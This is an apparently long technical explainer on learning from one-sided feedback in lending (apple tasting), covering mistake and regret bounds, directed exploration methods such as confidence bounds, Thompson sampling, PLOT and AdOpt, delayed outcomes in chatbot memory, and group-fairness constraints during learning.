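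A wrong rejection never raises the dimension, even though it lowers the budget and a class can shatter deeper trees when they are narrower. Suppose AL_b for the surviving rules is d when the learner rejects someone who would have repaid. It rejected because the rules agreeing with the rejection still shatter a tree of width b and depth d. If the rules that would have accepted shattered a tree of width b − 1 and depth greater than d, cutting that tree to depth d and putting both trees under this applicant would give a tree of width b and depth d + 1. This contradicts the assumption that d was the maximum. A similar argument shows that once the budget reaches 1, the learner accepts everyone whom any surviving rule would accept and makes no further wrong rejections.

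The conversion turns these limits into a bound of AL_w + 2√((w − 1)T), and the lender can choose any w for which AL_w is finite. The choice of w matters even when W = 1. For 1,000 income cutoffs, the surviving rules shatter an apple tree whenever there are at least as many cutoffs as paths. This gives the following figures.

| Starting budget w | Most false positives, full information | Most false negatives, full information | One-sided bound, T = 10,000 | One-sided bound, T = 1,000,000 |
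|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 0 | 999 | 999 |
| 2 | 44 | 1 | 244 | 2,044 |
| 3 | 18 | 2 | 301 | 2,846 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 609 | 6,009 |

The theorem puts this class in the bounded group, but the bound of 999 is the best only after about 228,000 applicants. With fewer applicants, the lender gets a better guarantee by risking one wrong rejection that it may take a while to discover. The rates describe what happens as T grows without limit, so the constants also matter for a lender with a few thousand applicants.

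### Repeating the same applicant

For the lower bound, the adversary takes an apple tree of width w and depth d that H shatters, and presents each applicant along a path in the tree d/w times in a row. The adversary knows the learner's algorithm but not the learner's future coin tosses. Before each block of identical applicants, it computes the probability that the learner will accept at least one of them.

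If the learner accepts at least one applicant in the block with probability at least one half, the adversary makes all the applicants in the block defaulters, and the learner makes at least half an error on average. If the probability is less than one half, the adversary makes them all good. The learner then rejects the whole block more than half the time, making d/w errors and receiving no feedback about them.

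The path ends after w good blocks or after d blocks in total. If it ends after w good blocks, the learner makes at least w × ½ × d/w = d/2 expected errors, ignoring rounding. If it reaches d blocks first, nearly all of them may be bad, but each adds at least half an error, so the total is similar. The adversary needs at most d × d/w applicants, so with T available it can set d to about √(wT). This argument works if H shatters apple trees of width w at any depth. The largest such width is W − 1.

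### From 12.5 to 201 errors

For the "one good type" class and T = 10,000 applicants, the general theorem gives a lower bound of ⅛√T = 12.5 errors and an upper bound of 1 + 2√T = 201. The bounds differ by a factor of about 16, but both grow as √T, so the optimal number of errors does too.

Much of the gap comes from rounding in the general lower bound, which has to hold for every class and horizon. In this example, the adversary can send 100 types in blocks of exactly 100. If it makes a block good, the learner makes at least 50 expected errors on that block. If it makes none good, the learner makes at least half an expected error on each of the 100 blocks. In both cases the total is at least 50, so the same argument gives a lower bound of 50 here.

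*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* contains a sharper argument for the same pool. The adversary decides in advance, at random, which type is good or that none is. With d types of d applicants each, it picks one of the types with total probability 2d/(3d + 1), and otherwise makes all of them bad. A sensible lender tests some number k of the types, one applicant at a time, and gives up if none repays. Its expected errors are

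(2d² + k(d − k)) / (3d + 1),

which is smallest when it tests nobody or is prepared to test every type. With d = 100, the minimum is about 66. The best possible guarantee for this class is therefore between 66 and 201 errors. With full information it is 1.

### When no rule is perfect

In the agnostic setting, the Littlestone dimension L alone determines the rate, up to a logarithmic factor. Raman and colleagues show that the best achievable worst-case regret over T rounds is at least √(LT/8) and at most 3√(LT ln T). This settled a question Helmbold and colleagues left open.

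With L = 1 and T = 10,000, the lower and upper bounds are 35 and 910 for both mirror-image classes. The "one bad type" class largely loses its advantage once labels can be noisy, because a single default could be an exception and so no longer identifies the bad type. The lower bound holds even with full information, so noise is enough to produce √T regret here, and one-sided feedback adds at most a logarithmic factor to the rate.

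The proof of the upper bound uses EXP4.AT with a finite list of predictors that can imitate every rule in H. Each predictor runs the Standard Optimal Algorithm but reverses its prediction in at most L rounds, which are fixed in advance. The predictor treats its own predictions as the true labels, so it needs no feedback. If the labels came from some rule h in H, the algorithm would make at most L errors, so the predictor that reverses exactly those rounds matches h in every round. About T^L predictors cover every choice of rounds, and putting N = T^L into EXP4.AT's bound of 3√(T ln N) gives the upper bound. The theorem shows how few errors are possible, but the method is not practical, because with L = 9 and 10,000 applicants the list would have up to 10³⁶ entries.

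### Learning without randomness

A lender may prefer not to decide loans at random. For classes with L = 1, Raman and colleagues give a deterministic learner that makes at most 1 + 2√T errors in the realizable setting, which is as good as the randomized guarantee. For the "one good type" class, the learner counts how many applicants of each type it has rejected and accepts the next one of that type once the count reaches √T. With 10,000 applicants, it accepts one after rejecting 100 of the same type, so it wrongly accepts at most 100 applicants and wrongly rejects at most 100 of the good type.

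They conjectured that every learnable class also has a deterministic learner, and Chase and Mehalel proved it. In the realizable setting, their learner's errors grow at most like √(LT log T), compared with √(LT) for a randomized learner, and for some classes no deterministic learner can do better. Avoiding randomness therefore increases errors by at most a factor of order √log T. Increasing T from 10,000 to a million raises this factor by only about 22 percent.

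The number of extra mistakes is much higher when the best rule makes errors. Chase and Mehalel again find three groups of classes when the best rule makes up to k errors, where k is at least 1.

| Class | Randomized learner | Deterministic learner |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | about k errors | about k errors |
| Hard | about k + √T | about √(kT) |
| Unlearnable | about T | about T |

These figures are total errors, not regret, and they omit constants and logarithmic factors. "One bad type" is an easy class. If the lender knows that the best rule makes k errors, it can accept everyone until some type has defaulted k + 1 times, then reject that type permanently. Any other type can default at most k times, since each default is an error for the best rule. The lender makes at most k + 1 errors on the bad type before rejecting it, plus the k errors that the best rule makes, for a total of at most 2k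 + 1.

In the "one good type" class, an adversary can exploit a deterministic testing schedule. Suppose the lender tests a type after every r rejections. The adversary knows which applicants the lender will test and can make the ones of the good type default. Each default adds one error to the best rule's total, but it makes the lender wrongly reject another r good applicants before the next test. The adversary can do this k times, causing about kr errors. Tests of bad types add up to T/r more. The sum is smallest when r = √(T/k), where it equals 2√(kT).

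With 10,000 applicants and k = 100, the formulas in the table give about 200 errors for a randomized learner and 1,000 for a deterministic one. If the best rule misclassifies about a tenth of all applicants, k is T/10 and √(kT) is 0.32T, so the deterministic learner's excess errors never become a small share of the total. Randomness protects the lender because the adversary cannot tell which good applicants the lender will test. Ordinary borrowers do not time their defaults to mislead a lender, though a fraudster who worked out the testing schedule might.

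### Choosing which applicant to consider next

So far the lender has had to decide on each applicant as they arrive. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, by Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, gives the lender all T applications at the start and lets it choose the order in which to decide on them. The adversary can choose each label as the game proceeds.

Income cutoffs are easy to learn when the lender can choose the order in which it considers applicants. It starts with the highest income and works down, accepting everyone until somebody defaults, and then rejects everyone left. This produces at most one error. When an adversary picks the applicants, no method can guarantee that errors will grow more slowly than linearly with the number of applicants.

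In the realizable setting, errors can now grow in four ways, which depend on three properties of H.

- The *VC dimension* is the size of the largest set of applicants to whom rules in H can assign every possible combination of labels.
- The *∅-centred star number* is the size of the largest set of applicants such that one rule in H rejects them all and, for each of them, another rule accepts that applicant and rejects the others.
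- The *self-directed dimension* is the number of errors a deterministic learner needs if it can choose the order and sees every label.

| Properties of H | Errors as T grows |
|---|---|
| Star number and self-directed dimension finite | stay bounded |
| Star number finite, self-directed dimension infinite | grow without limit, at most like log T |
| VC dimension finite, star number infinite | grow like √T, up to logarithmic factors |
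| VC dimension infinite | grow like T |

Income cutoffs have a star number of 1, because no cutoff accepts a lower income and rejects a higher one. The "one good type" class has an infinite star number. Choosing the order does not help much there, because all untested types look equally promising. The lower bound of 66 errors still applies.

For classes in the √T group, the paper's algorithm repeatedly accepts the applicant whom the largest share of surviving rules would accept. Before each choice, it discards rules that would accept only a few of the remaining applicants, because wrongly rejecting those few would add few errors. A reasonable share of the rules that are left would then accept some applicant, so a default by the chosen applicant eliminates at least that share. When no rules are left, the algorithm rejects everyone who remains. It makes at most 2√(VC × T log T) + 1 errors,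 where VC is the VC dimension.

When the star number is finite, the lender can do much better by adding every rule of the form "accept if any of these rules would accept", which leaves the star number unchanged. Mathematicians have recently shown that in any finite family closed under such combinations, apart from a trivial one, there is an applicant whom at least 38 percent of the rules would accept. Accepting that applicant either gains a good borrower or eliminates at least 38 percent of the rules, so the errors grow at most like log T.

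A finite star number does not guarantee that errors stay bounded. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami constructed a class with a star number of 2 whose errors grow at least like log log T. The exact rate for such classes remains open. They had expected only three rates and spent a long time trying to prove that a finite star number keeps errors bounded, until GPT 5.6 Pro pointed them to a 1999 construction by Christian Kuhlmann, on which they based their counterexample.

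When no rule is perfect, regret grows like √(VC × T), up to a logarithmic factor. The learner may choose the order of applicants, but the proof does not need this. The learner lists every labelling of the pool that rules in H can produce and runs EXP4.AT on the list. For income cutoffs and 10,000 applicants with different incomes, there are 10,001 such labellings, and EXP4.AT's regret is at most about 910. A lender that has seen all the application files beforehand can therefore avoid linear regret even if somebody else fixes the order.

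### Applicants from a stable population

A guarantee for the worst sequence of applicants also holds when applicants are drawn from a stable population, so a lender can rely on the upper bounds in either case. The lower bounds may not hold for a stable population, because they may depend on sequences that such a population would hardly ever produce.

Suppose a lender knows that some income cutoff perfectly separates applicants who would repay from those who would default. It accepts anyone whose income is higher than that of every borrower who has defaulted so far. It never rejects a good applicant, and it makes an error only when a defaulter has a higher income than all previous defaulters. If 3,000 of 10,000 applicants would default and they arrive in rising order of income, the lender makes 3,000 errors. If they arrive in random order, the i-th defaulter has a higher income than all previous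 ones with probability 1/i, so the expected number of errors is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/3,000, or about 8.6.

More generally, the number of errors depends on the VC dimension rather than the Littlestone dimension. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* gives a method for when the adversary fixes all labels in advance. The learner accepts a random sample of about √(VC × T) applicants and uses their labels to predict the rest. It chooses predictions so that each is wrong with probability at most VC divided by the sample size. Sampling and prediction each add about √(VC × T) errors, and the expected total is at most 2√(VC × T) + 1. The first few hundred applicants from a stable population are already a random sample, so a lender can use the method without choosing the order of applicants.

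Linear scoring rules with ten features and a constant have an infinite Littlestone dimension, so an adversary can force errors that grow in proportion to the number of applicants. Their VC dimension is 11. If 10,000 applicants come from a stable population and some such rule fits their labels perfectly, the method makes at most 664 errors in expectation.

For the "one good type" class, the √T lower bound (66 errors) holds even if the lender picks the order of applicants, so it also holds if they arrive shuffled. But the bound requires a population with about √T types, so a longer horizon requires a more varied population. If a lender's applicants always come from the same 100 types and a perfect rule exists, the lender can test each type once and make at most 100 errors, whether it sees 10,000 applicants or a million. Repayment of real loans is partly random, so testing a type once reveals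 very little about it.

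## Favouring uncertain applicants: statistical models and neural networks

Random overrides accept all rejected applicants with equal probability, even though a lender that has already seen 500 borrowers of one type default learns almost nothing from accepting another. *Directed exploration* concentrates the extra acceptances on applicants whose repayment rate is still uncertain. The lender accepts an applicant if a profitable repayment rate is plausible given the evidence, even when its best guess is that the loan will lose money.

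### What one trial loan is worth

Suppose a lender knows nothing about a new group and treats every repayment rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so its estimate is the average, 0.5. The break-even probability is 0.55, so a loan earns the repayment probability minus 0.55 on average. The discount factor is 0.9, so profit on each applicant counts 0.9 times as much as profit on the one before. A greedy lender never lends to this group and earns nothing from it.

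One trial loan loses 0.05 on average. With probability one half the borrower repays, which raises the estimate to 2/3. Lending to the whole group is then worth 2/3 − 0.55 = 0.117 per applicant, and all future applicants together count as 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, so the total is 1.05. If the borrower defaults, the lender can stop. The trial is therefore worth at least

−0.05 + ½ × 1.05 = 0.475.

The true value is higher, because a lender that continues after a repayment can still stop later if defaults pile up.

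Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, finds the best policy for this kind of model. The lender's position depends on two numbers, its estimate p̂ and the amount of evidence n behind it, where the uniform starting belief counts as two outcomes. With break-even point c and discount factor γ, the value of a position is

V(n, p̂) = max{0, p̂ − c + γ[p̂ V(after a repayment) + (1 − p̂) V(after a default)]}.

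The 0 stands for rejection. A rejection leaves the evidence unchanged, so a lender that finds it best to reject once will reject forever. Wei proves that the best policy accepts whenever p̂ is above a cutoff, and that this cutoff starts low and rises towards c as outcomes accumulate. A lender can compute the cutoff by working backwards from a very large n, where the repayment rate is effectively known. For n up to 1,000, this takes less than a second on a laptop.

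The lender's decision should therefore depend on the number of outcomes behind an estimate as well as the estimate itself. With no outcomes and an estimated repayment rate of 0.5, the lender should make a trial loan. After 98 loans, 49 of them repaid, the estimate is still 0.5, but the true rate is now unlikely to be much above 0.55, and another loan would cost more than the information is worth.

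A policy that maximises discounted profit can still exclude a good group. In the example, a default on the first loan lowers the estimate to 1/3, and the best policy is then to stop lending to the group permanently. If the group's true repayment rate is 70 percent, there is a 30 percent chance of this. The lender stops after one default because, with discounting, its whole future counts as only nine applicants. Wei also considers a lender that maximises average profit over an unlimited future without discounting. The best policies for this lender always leave some chance of acceptance, however bad the record, because the losses from learning become negligible in a long enough average. This result does not show how much the lender should explore.

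*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) shows that when applicants come in a limited number of types, the best policy applies the rule separately to each type. This puts small groups at a disadvantage. If the new group makes up 5 percent of applicants, its future members count as 0.45 applicants instead of 9. Even if a single loan revealed the group's exact repayment rate, the expected gain from future members would be 0.046, less than the 0.05 that the loan costs, so a lender that explores only for profit would never try the group.

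The rising cutoff also favours early applicants, who get what Wei calls the "benefit of the doubt". A later applicant with the same file can face a higher cutoff.

### Upper confidence bounds

Most lenders use too many features to treat each type of applicant separately, so they need a measure of uncertainty about each applicant that takes into account the outcomes of similar applicants. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, by Heinrich Jiang, Qijia Jiang and Aldo Pacchiano, provides one for *generalized linear models*. Such a model computes a score xᵀβ, a weighted sum of the applicant's features, and converts it into an expected outcome μ(xᵀβ) using a known increasing function μ. Logistic regression is the usual choice for predicting repayment.

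The paper first proves that an uncorrected greedy learner can fail even after a random starting sample that includes every kind of applicant. Suppose a tenth of applicants belong to a group whose features don't overlap with anyone else's, so other people's outcomes provide no information about it. The group's true average outcome is 0.2 above the cutoff, and the noise in each outcome has a standard deviation of 1. If the learner starts with 25 outcomes from this group, its estimate of the average has a standard error of 0.2 and falls below the cutoff with probability 16 percent. When that happens, the learner rejects the group forever and loses 0.2 on each member, or about 200 over 10,000 applicants.

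The proposed rule adds a bonus to the estimate and accepts if

μ(xᵀβ) + ρ√(xᵀA⁻¹x) > c.

Here ρ sets how cautious the lender is about rejecting, and A is the sum of xxᵀ over all the applicants it has accepted. If the features only record which group an applicant belongs to, A counts the loans in each group, and the bonus is ρ/√n for a group with n loans. With ρ = 0.3, a break-even point of 0.5 and an estimate of 0.4, the lender accepts an applicant from a group with four loans, because 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55 is above 0.5, but rejects one from a group with 100 loans, because 0.4 + 0.03 = 0.43 is below it. With richer features, the bonus is larger the less an applicant resembles earlier borrowers.

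The proof relies on choosing ρ so that, with high confidence, the true repayment probability differs from the estimate by at most the bonus. Every rejection is then correct, because even the estimate plus the bonus is below break-even. The lender's only mistakes are loans to people below break-even, and each of these loses at most twice the bonus. In the group example, the bonuses over n loans add up to about 2ρ√n, so the total loss grows like √n.

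Jiang and colleagues prove that the adaptive rule's total loss over any sequence of T applicants is at most of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Each wrong decision adds its distance from break-even to the loss, so the total equals regret in expected profit. Ignoring constants, their bounds guarantee an average loss of 0.01 after on the order of 10,000 applicants for the adaptive rule, and after a million for a learner that accepts everyone for a while and then stops learning. The adaptive rule makes no random decisions, which may make it easier to defend to an applicant.

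Those constants can be large. The bound is proportional to the steepest slope of μ divided by the flattest, a ratio of about 25 for a logistic model that has to cover repayment probabilities up to 99 percent. The rule also depends on the model being correct, since a bonus for uncertainty about β does not account for the possibility that no β fits.

The experiments used ten public datasets with complete outcomes. Whenever a method rejected a case, the researchers hid that case's outcome. Each method started with 5 percent of the data. The confidence rule had the lowest loss in 18 of 20 comparisons with linear regression and 15 of 20 with logistic regression. The table shows the logistic regression results for two credit datasets, with the cutoff set so that 50 or 70 percent of applicants fall below it.

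| Dataset and cutoff | Greedy | Random extra acceptances | Same bonus for everyone | Confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, 50% | 35.7 | 33.6 | 23.2 | 20.3 |
| German Credit, 70% | 42.6 | 42.2 | 40.3 | 37.1 |
| Australian Credit, 50% | 21.9 | 21.9 | 20.8 | 20.4 |
| Australian Credit, 70% | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.4 |

In the first row, most of the improvement comes from being lenient early on, which the uniform bonus also achieves. Tailoring the bonus to each applicant adds less. In the last row, exploration hardly matters. The figures somewhat overstate the performance of every method except greedy, because the researchers tuned the amount of exploration separately for each dataset, using outcomes that a real lender would not have.

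### Randomised alternatives

*Thompson sampling* draws one model at random, with probability proportional to its plausibility given the evidence, and follows it for one decision. In the earlier example, a lender with no outcomes would draw a repayment rate above 0.55, and so accept, 45 percent of the time. After 98 loans with 49 repayments, it would accept about 16 percent of the time. *Apple Tasting Revisited* reports that this kind of method outperformed an earlier confidence-bound algorithm in experiments on logistic models, while keeping a theoretical guarantee.

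*Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* (An, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version of each approach. Its confidence-bound method for logistic models accepts an applicant if the estimated probability is above the cutoff, or too close to it to be sure which side the true probability is on. The method's regret is of order √T in general, up to logarithmic factors, but only of order log²T if every applicant's true probability is at least some fixed distance from the cutoff.

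Their second method works with any model that a lender can keep updating to predict outcomes well, including a neural network. It gives the decision with the higher predicted loss a probability of 1/(2 + γg), where g is the difference in predicted loss between the two decisions and γ is now a setting that controls exploration. With γ = 100, the lender goes against its model a quarter of the time when g is 0.02, but only 2.4 percent of the time when g is 0.4. Because both decisions always have a positive probability, the lender can later use inverse-probability weighting to evaluate other rules. However, the lender sometimes rejects people it expects to repay, and it learns nothing from these rejections.

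An and colleagues tested both methods on routing questions between a small, cheap language model and a large one. Calling the large model counts as an acceptance, because the system must call it to learn whether the two models' answers differ. They compared their methods only with always using one model and with choosing at random, so the test does not show whether these methods beat other directed methods.

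### PLOT: retraining with a pretend success

Neural networks make confidence bounds harder to construct because they learn their features from the data. Methods such as NeuralUCB compute a bonus from these learned features. Pacchiano and colleagues warn that a network trained on a skewed sample may stop responding to some features, and that a bonus added afterwards cannot restore the uncertainty about them. Their method, Pseudo-Label Optimism (PLOT), builds optimism into the training data instead.

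1. Accept everyone in the first batch of applicants, and train a network on their outcomes.
2. When a new batch arrives, find the applicants whom the network would reject. Select each of them with probability ε.
3. Copy the network. Add the selected applicants to the copy's training data as if they had repaid, and train it further.
4. Accept the applicants to whom the copy gives at least an even chance of repaying.
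5. Record the true outcomes of those accepted, discard the copy and its pretend labels, and continue training the original network.

If the lender has seen few similar people, one pretend repayment can change the copy's prediction, and the applicant gets a loan. If many similar people have defaulted, their outcomes outweigh the pretend repayment, and the copy still rejects the applicant. When the lender wrongly accepts someone, the resulting default makes another wrong acceptance less likely.

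A simple tally shows how favouring uncertain applicants works and where it can fall short. The earlier lender starts with five past outcomes and accepts applicants while repayments outnumber defaults. In this version, it also counts W pretend repayments before each decision and removes them afterwards. The table shows the chance that it eventually shuts out the group that repays 70 percent of the time, and the average number of extra errors it makes on the group that repays 30 percent of the time.

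| Pretend repayments, W | Chance of shutting out the 70% group | Extra errors on the 30% group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 32.6% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 23.3% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 11.7% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 6.8% | 1.3 |

The extra errors add little compared with the 0.4 errors per applicant that a permanent exclusion causes. But no fixed W removes the risk entirely, since a long enough run of defaults will outweigh any fixed number of pretend repayments.

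Pacchiano and colleagues prove that PLOT's regret grows only logarithmically, but their conditions are much narrower than the problem they set out to solve. Applicants must come independently from a fixed population, whereas the bank loan problem allows the mix to change. The log-odds of repayment must vary gradually with the features, and no applicant's log-odds may be within some distance τ of zero. With τ = 0.4, no applicant could have a repayment probability between about 40 and 60 percent. The theorem also covers only a version of PLOT that sets ε to 1, handles one applicant at a time, weights the pretend label on a special schedule, and trains the copy only on past applicants very close to the new one.

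The experiments used none of these special settings. The pretend label had the same weight as a real one, and the network trained on all past data in batches of 32. The datasets were census data on incomes, a bank's marketing records and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which the digit 5 counted as a good applicant. Over 2,000 batches and five runs, PLOT's regret was competitive with that of greedy learning, random exploration and NeuralUCB on the first two datasets and lower on MNIST. Among cases the original network would have rejected, PLOT was three to five times more likely to accept a good one than a bad one. The retraining step therefore does more than pick applicants at random, but the theorem does not explain the results.

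### Choosing whom to reconsider

PLOT picks the candidates for its pretend labels at random. AdOpt, the method Gal, Singh and colleagues (2023) introduce in *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret*, picks them with a second classifier instead. This classifier is trained by *adversarial domain adaptation*, which uses three networks. One encodes each applicant's features, another predicts repayment from the encoding, and a third predicts whether the encoding belongs to a past borrower or a new applicant. The encoder is trained to make the repayment predictions more accurate and the third network's predictions less accurate, so the encoding hides the differences between past borrowers and new applicants.

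This makes the classifier optimistic, because it predicts success about equally often for past borrowers and new applicants. A good lender's borrowers repay more often than applicants in general would, so the classifier overrates new applicants. On the census data, it predicted success for 66 percent of cases, though only 24 percent were good. It found 83 percent of the good cases, compared with 59 percent for an ordinary network, but only 31 percent of its positive predictions were right, compared with 78 percent for the ordinary network. AdOpt therefore uses it only to select rejected applicants for reconsideration, and the final decision comes from PLOT's retraining step.

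Gal and colleagues ran each method 25 times, with five different ways of sampling the data, on the census data, MNIST and two credit datasets. AdOpt had significantly lower regret than PLOT on all four. PLOT only tied with NeuralUCB on average across MNIST and one of the credit datasets. They attribute PLOT's better result on MNIST in 2021 to that study's use of a single sampling method. This is a reason to be careful with all these rankings, including AdOpt's.

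The comparisons date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly use small models and standard datasets; PLOT's network, for example, had two layers of 40 units. The 2026 tests by An and colleagues and Ji and colleagues do not include PLOT or AdOpt, so they do not show how these methods would rank with current models or on a lender's own applicants.

### When outcomes arrive late

All the methods so far update as soon as they accept somebody. When outcomes are delayed, a lender must decide how to treat loans that are still running. Ji and colleagues study this problem in the chatbot with limited memory, which gets feedback only on the facts it stores. A stored fact counts as a success once the chatbot retrieves it for a later answer and it proves useful. Until then it is labelled 0, which may mean that the fact is useless or that it has not been needed yet.

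Their solution is to wait a fixed number of rounds, m, and record a 1 if the fact was used by then and a 0 otherwise. If a share κ of useful facts are used within the window, the recorded success rate is κ times the true one, so the algorithm has to multiply its cutoff by κ as well. Suppose storing a fact is worthwhile when its chance of use is at least 25 percent, and κ is 0.8. A fact with a 30 percent chance of use has only a 24 percent chance of recording a success. It would fail the original cutoff, but it passes the corrected cutoff of 20 percent.

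Ordinary bandit problems do not need this correction, because the delay shrinks the estimates for all options by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. Here the learner compares an estimate with a fixed cutoff, so it must know κ. A bank that can tolerate a lifetime default rate of 10 percent, and knows that 60 percent of defaults happen in the first year, would likewise compare its first-year default rate with 6 percent. The method assumes that delays follow the same pattern for every fact, so it would underestimate the usefulness of a fact that matters once a year, such as an anniversary.

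The algorithm adds a confidence bonus to its estimate, as in the rule for generalized linear models, and enlarges the bonus while recent outcomes are pending. This offsets the provisional zeros, which would otherwise make it too strict. It also starts from a model trained on other users. Its regret is at most of order

min{Tε, (d√T + md)/κ},

up to logarithmic factors, where ε now measures the error in the starting model and d is the number of features. Early on, a good starting model keeps regret low. Later, learning from the current user takes over. If the window m is no longer than about √T, the delay does not change the growth rate.

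Ji and colleagues tested this on computer-generated conversation histories for 20 users, with a memory that discarded its oldest fact when full. For the longer histories, the table shows the percentage of later uses for which the needed fact was still in memory.

| Method | Room for 120 facts | Room for 500 | Room for 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 20.2 | 50.8 | 65.7 |
| Learn from this user only | 20.8 | 51.2 | 66.8 |
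| Fixed model from other users | 24.7 | 55.2 | 66.1 |
| Start from other users, then learn | 25.2 | 56.1 | 69.2 |
| Perfect knowledge | 54.3 | 97.5 | 100 |

Exploration without prior data barely improved on storing everything, perhaps because an optimistic learner that knows little accepts nearly everything. With a small memory, most of the gain came from other users' data. The fixed model narrowly beat the combined method in 4 of the 18 comparisons across both sets of histories. Learning from the current user made a larger difference when the memory had room for 800 facts and the chatbot could keep more of them long enough to see whether they were useful.

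## Equal treatment of groups while learning

If directed exploration gives extra loans mostly to applicants from one group, the lender treats groups differently in order to learn. Lenders also have trouble checking whether they treat groups equally, because most measures of equal treatment depend on whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

### Three measures of equal treatment

| Measure | What must match across groups | Can the lender calculate it? |
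|---|---|---|
| Equal acceptance rates | among all applicants, the share who get a loan | yes |
| Equal false positive rates | among people who would default, the share who get a loan | no |
| Equal false negative rates | among people who would repay, the share who do not get a loan | no |

Equal acceptance rates are also called "demographic parity" or "statistical parity". Bechavod and colleagues use "equal opportunity" to mean either equal false positive rates or equal false negative rates. In lending, the term fits equal false negative rates best, because people who would repay then have the same chance of a loan whatever their group.

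Missing outcomes can leave the error rates very uncertain. Suppose a lender accepts 500 of a group's 1,000 applicants, and 60 of those borrowers default. If all 500 rejected applicants would also have defaulted, the false positive rate is 60 in 560, or 11 percent. If none would have, it is 100 percent. The false negative rate could be anything from 0 to 53 percent.

All three measures are group averages. *Online Learning with Multiple Fairness Regularizers via Graph-Structured Feedback* (2025) points out that a rule can satisfy them and still be unfair to individual members of a group. Treating similar individuals consistently is a separate requirement.

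### Fair on the labelled applicants, unfair on the rest

Bechavod and colleagues warn that if a lender equalises error rates across groups using only the applicants whose outcomes it knows, the resulting rule can still have very unequal error rates in the whole population.

Suppose that 300 people in each of two groups would default. A lender's old rule accepted 200 of them from group A and 50 from group B, so the lender has labels for only those 250. The table shows how many of these 600 people would be accepted under a new rule the lender is considering.

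| People who would default | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled (the old rule accepted them) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Unlabelled (the old rule rejected them) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 110 of 250 (44%) |
| Everyone | 60 of 300 (20%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |

An audit of the labelled applicants finds equal false positive rates, but the true rates differ by 20 percentage points.

### A constraint that applies in every round

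Bechavod and colleagues require equal treatment in the true population in every round, including the first, before the lender has learned anything. Applicants come independently from a fixed population, and the lender can see which of two groups each applicant belongs to. In each round, the lender chooses a mixture π, which assigns a probability to each rule in H, then draws a rule from π and applies it to the next applicant.

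The gap of a mixture is its false positive rate in one group minus its rate in the other:

Δ(π) = FPR₁(π) − FPR₂(π).

A mixture is γ-fair if its gap is between −γ and γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, all mixtures the lender uses over the T rounds must be γ-fair. The same results hold for false negative rates, and the technique also works for acceptance rates.

Regret is measured against the most accurate γ-fair mixture, but the lender gets a slightly looser limit, γ plus some slack. Without the slack, the lender could not in general compete with this benchmark, because the most accurate fair mixture often lies exactly on the limit. If γ is 0.050, no finite sample can show whether such a mixture has a gap of 0.050 or 0.051, so a lender held to γ would have to keep avoiding that mixture.

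The constraint also restricts how the lender explores. Suppose a rule has a false positive rate of 20 percent in both groups, and the lender overrides 5 percent of its rejections in group B because it knows less about that group. The false positive rate in group B rises to 20 + 0.05 × 80 = 24 percent, which is 4 points higher than in group A, even though the lender is trying to learn about a group it may have neglected.

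Overriding rejections in both groups with the same probability p causes no such problem. It raises a false positive rate of f to f + p(1 − f), so a gap of Δ between the groups shrinks to (1 − p)Δ. When p = 1, the lender accepts everyone, including all applicants who would default. Both groups then have false positive and acceptance rates of 100 percent and a false negative rate of zero. Rejecting everyone is equally fair by these measures, but the lender learns nothing from it.

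### Why a fair rule may be a mixture of two

Bechavod and colleagues illustrate mixtures of rules with a pool split equally between women and men, where half of each group would repay. One rule accepts every woman and no men, so its false positive rate is 100 percent for women and zero for men. Another does the reverse. If the lender tosses a fair coin for each applicant to choose between the two rules, everyone has an even chance of a loan and both groups have the same error rates.

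The lender has to toss the coin separately for each applicant. A bank that tossed it once a month and applied the result to everyone would exclude all men or all women for that month, even though its mixture would be the same. The mixture is also useless for predicting repayment, so a policy can satisfy a constraint on groups without being accurate.

More useful mixtures combine two reasonably accurate rules with gaps in opposite directions. Suppose one rule has an error rate of 10 percent and a gap of 12 points, and another has an error rate of 14 percent and a gap of −4 points. Using the first a quarter of the time and the second otherwise gives a gap of ¼ × 12 − ¾ × 4 = 0 and an error rate of 13 percent. If the limit on the gap is 4 points, the lender can use each rule half the time, and its error rate falls to 12 percent.

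A lender never needs to mix more than two rules. Each rule can be plotted as a point on a graph of error rate against gap. The number of people in each group who would default does not depend on the rule, so a mixture's error rate and gap are weighted averages of those of its rules. All mixtures therefore fill the polygon around the points. The fairness limit restricts the lender to a strip of this polygon, and some point on the polygon's edge has the lowest error rate within the strip. That point is a mixture of the two rules at the ends of its edge, or a single rule if it is a corner.

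### The two-phase algorithm

The algorithm of Bechavod and colleagues works as follows for a class of N rules.

1. Accept everyone for the first T₀ rounds and record the outcomes. T₀ is of order √(T ln(N/δ)).
2. Use those outcomes to estimate the gap of every mixture of at most two rules. Keep as candidates the mixtures whose estimated gap is at most γ plus a small margin.
3. For the remaining rounds, run a contextual bandit algorithm that chooses among the candidates, using altered losses that the lender knows even after a rejection.

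Listing every weighted pair of rules would be too slow, since 1,000 rules already form about 500,000 pairs, each with many possible weights. The algorithm instead searches them with an ordinary training routine, or solver, that accepts a separate penalty for each decision about each applicant.

To keep the gap within the limit, the algorithm adds a penalty with weight λ. Suppose the phase of accepting everyone produced n₁ defaulters in group 1 and n₂ in group 2, and that group 1 has the higher false positive rate. Accepting one of the n₁ defaulters now adds λ/n₁ to the loss, and accepting one of the n₂ subtracts λ/n₂. These changes add up to λ times the gap, so the solver's task is still an ordinary problem, with different losses. The algorithm raises λ if the gap is too large and lowers it if the gap is below the limit. The average of the rules it finds is close to the best fair mixture,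 and a last step reduces this average to two rules.

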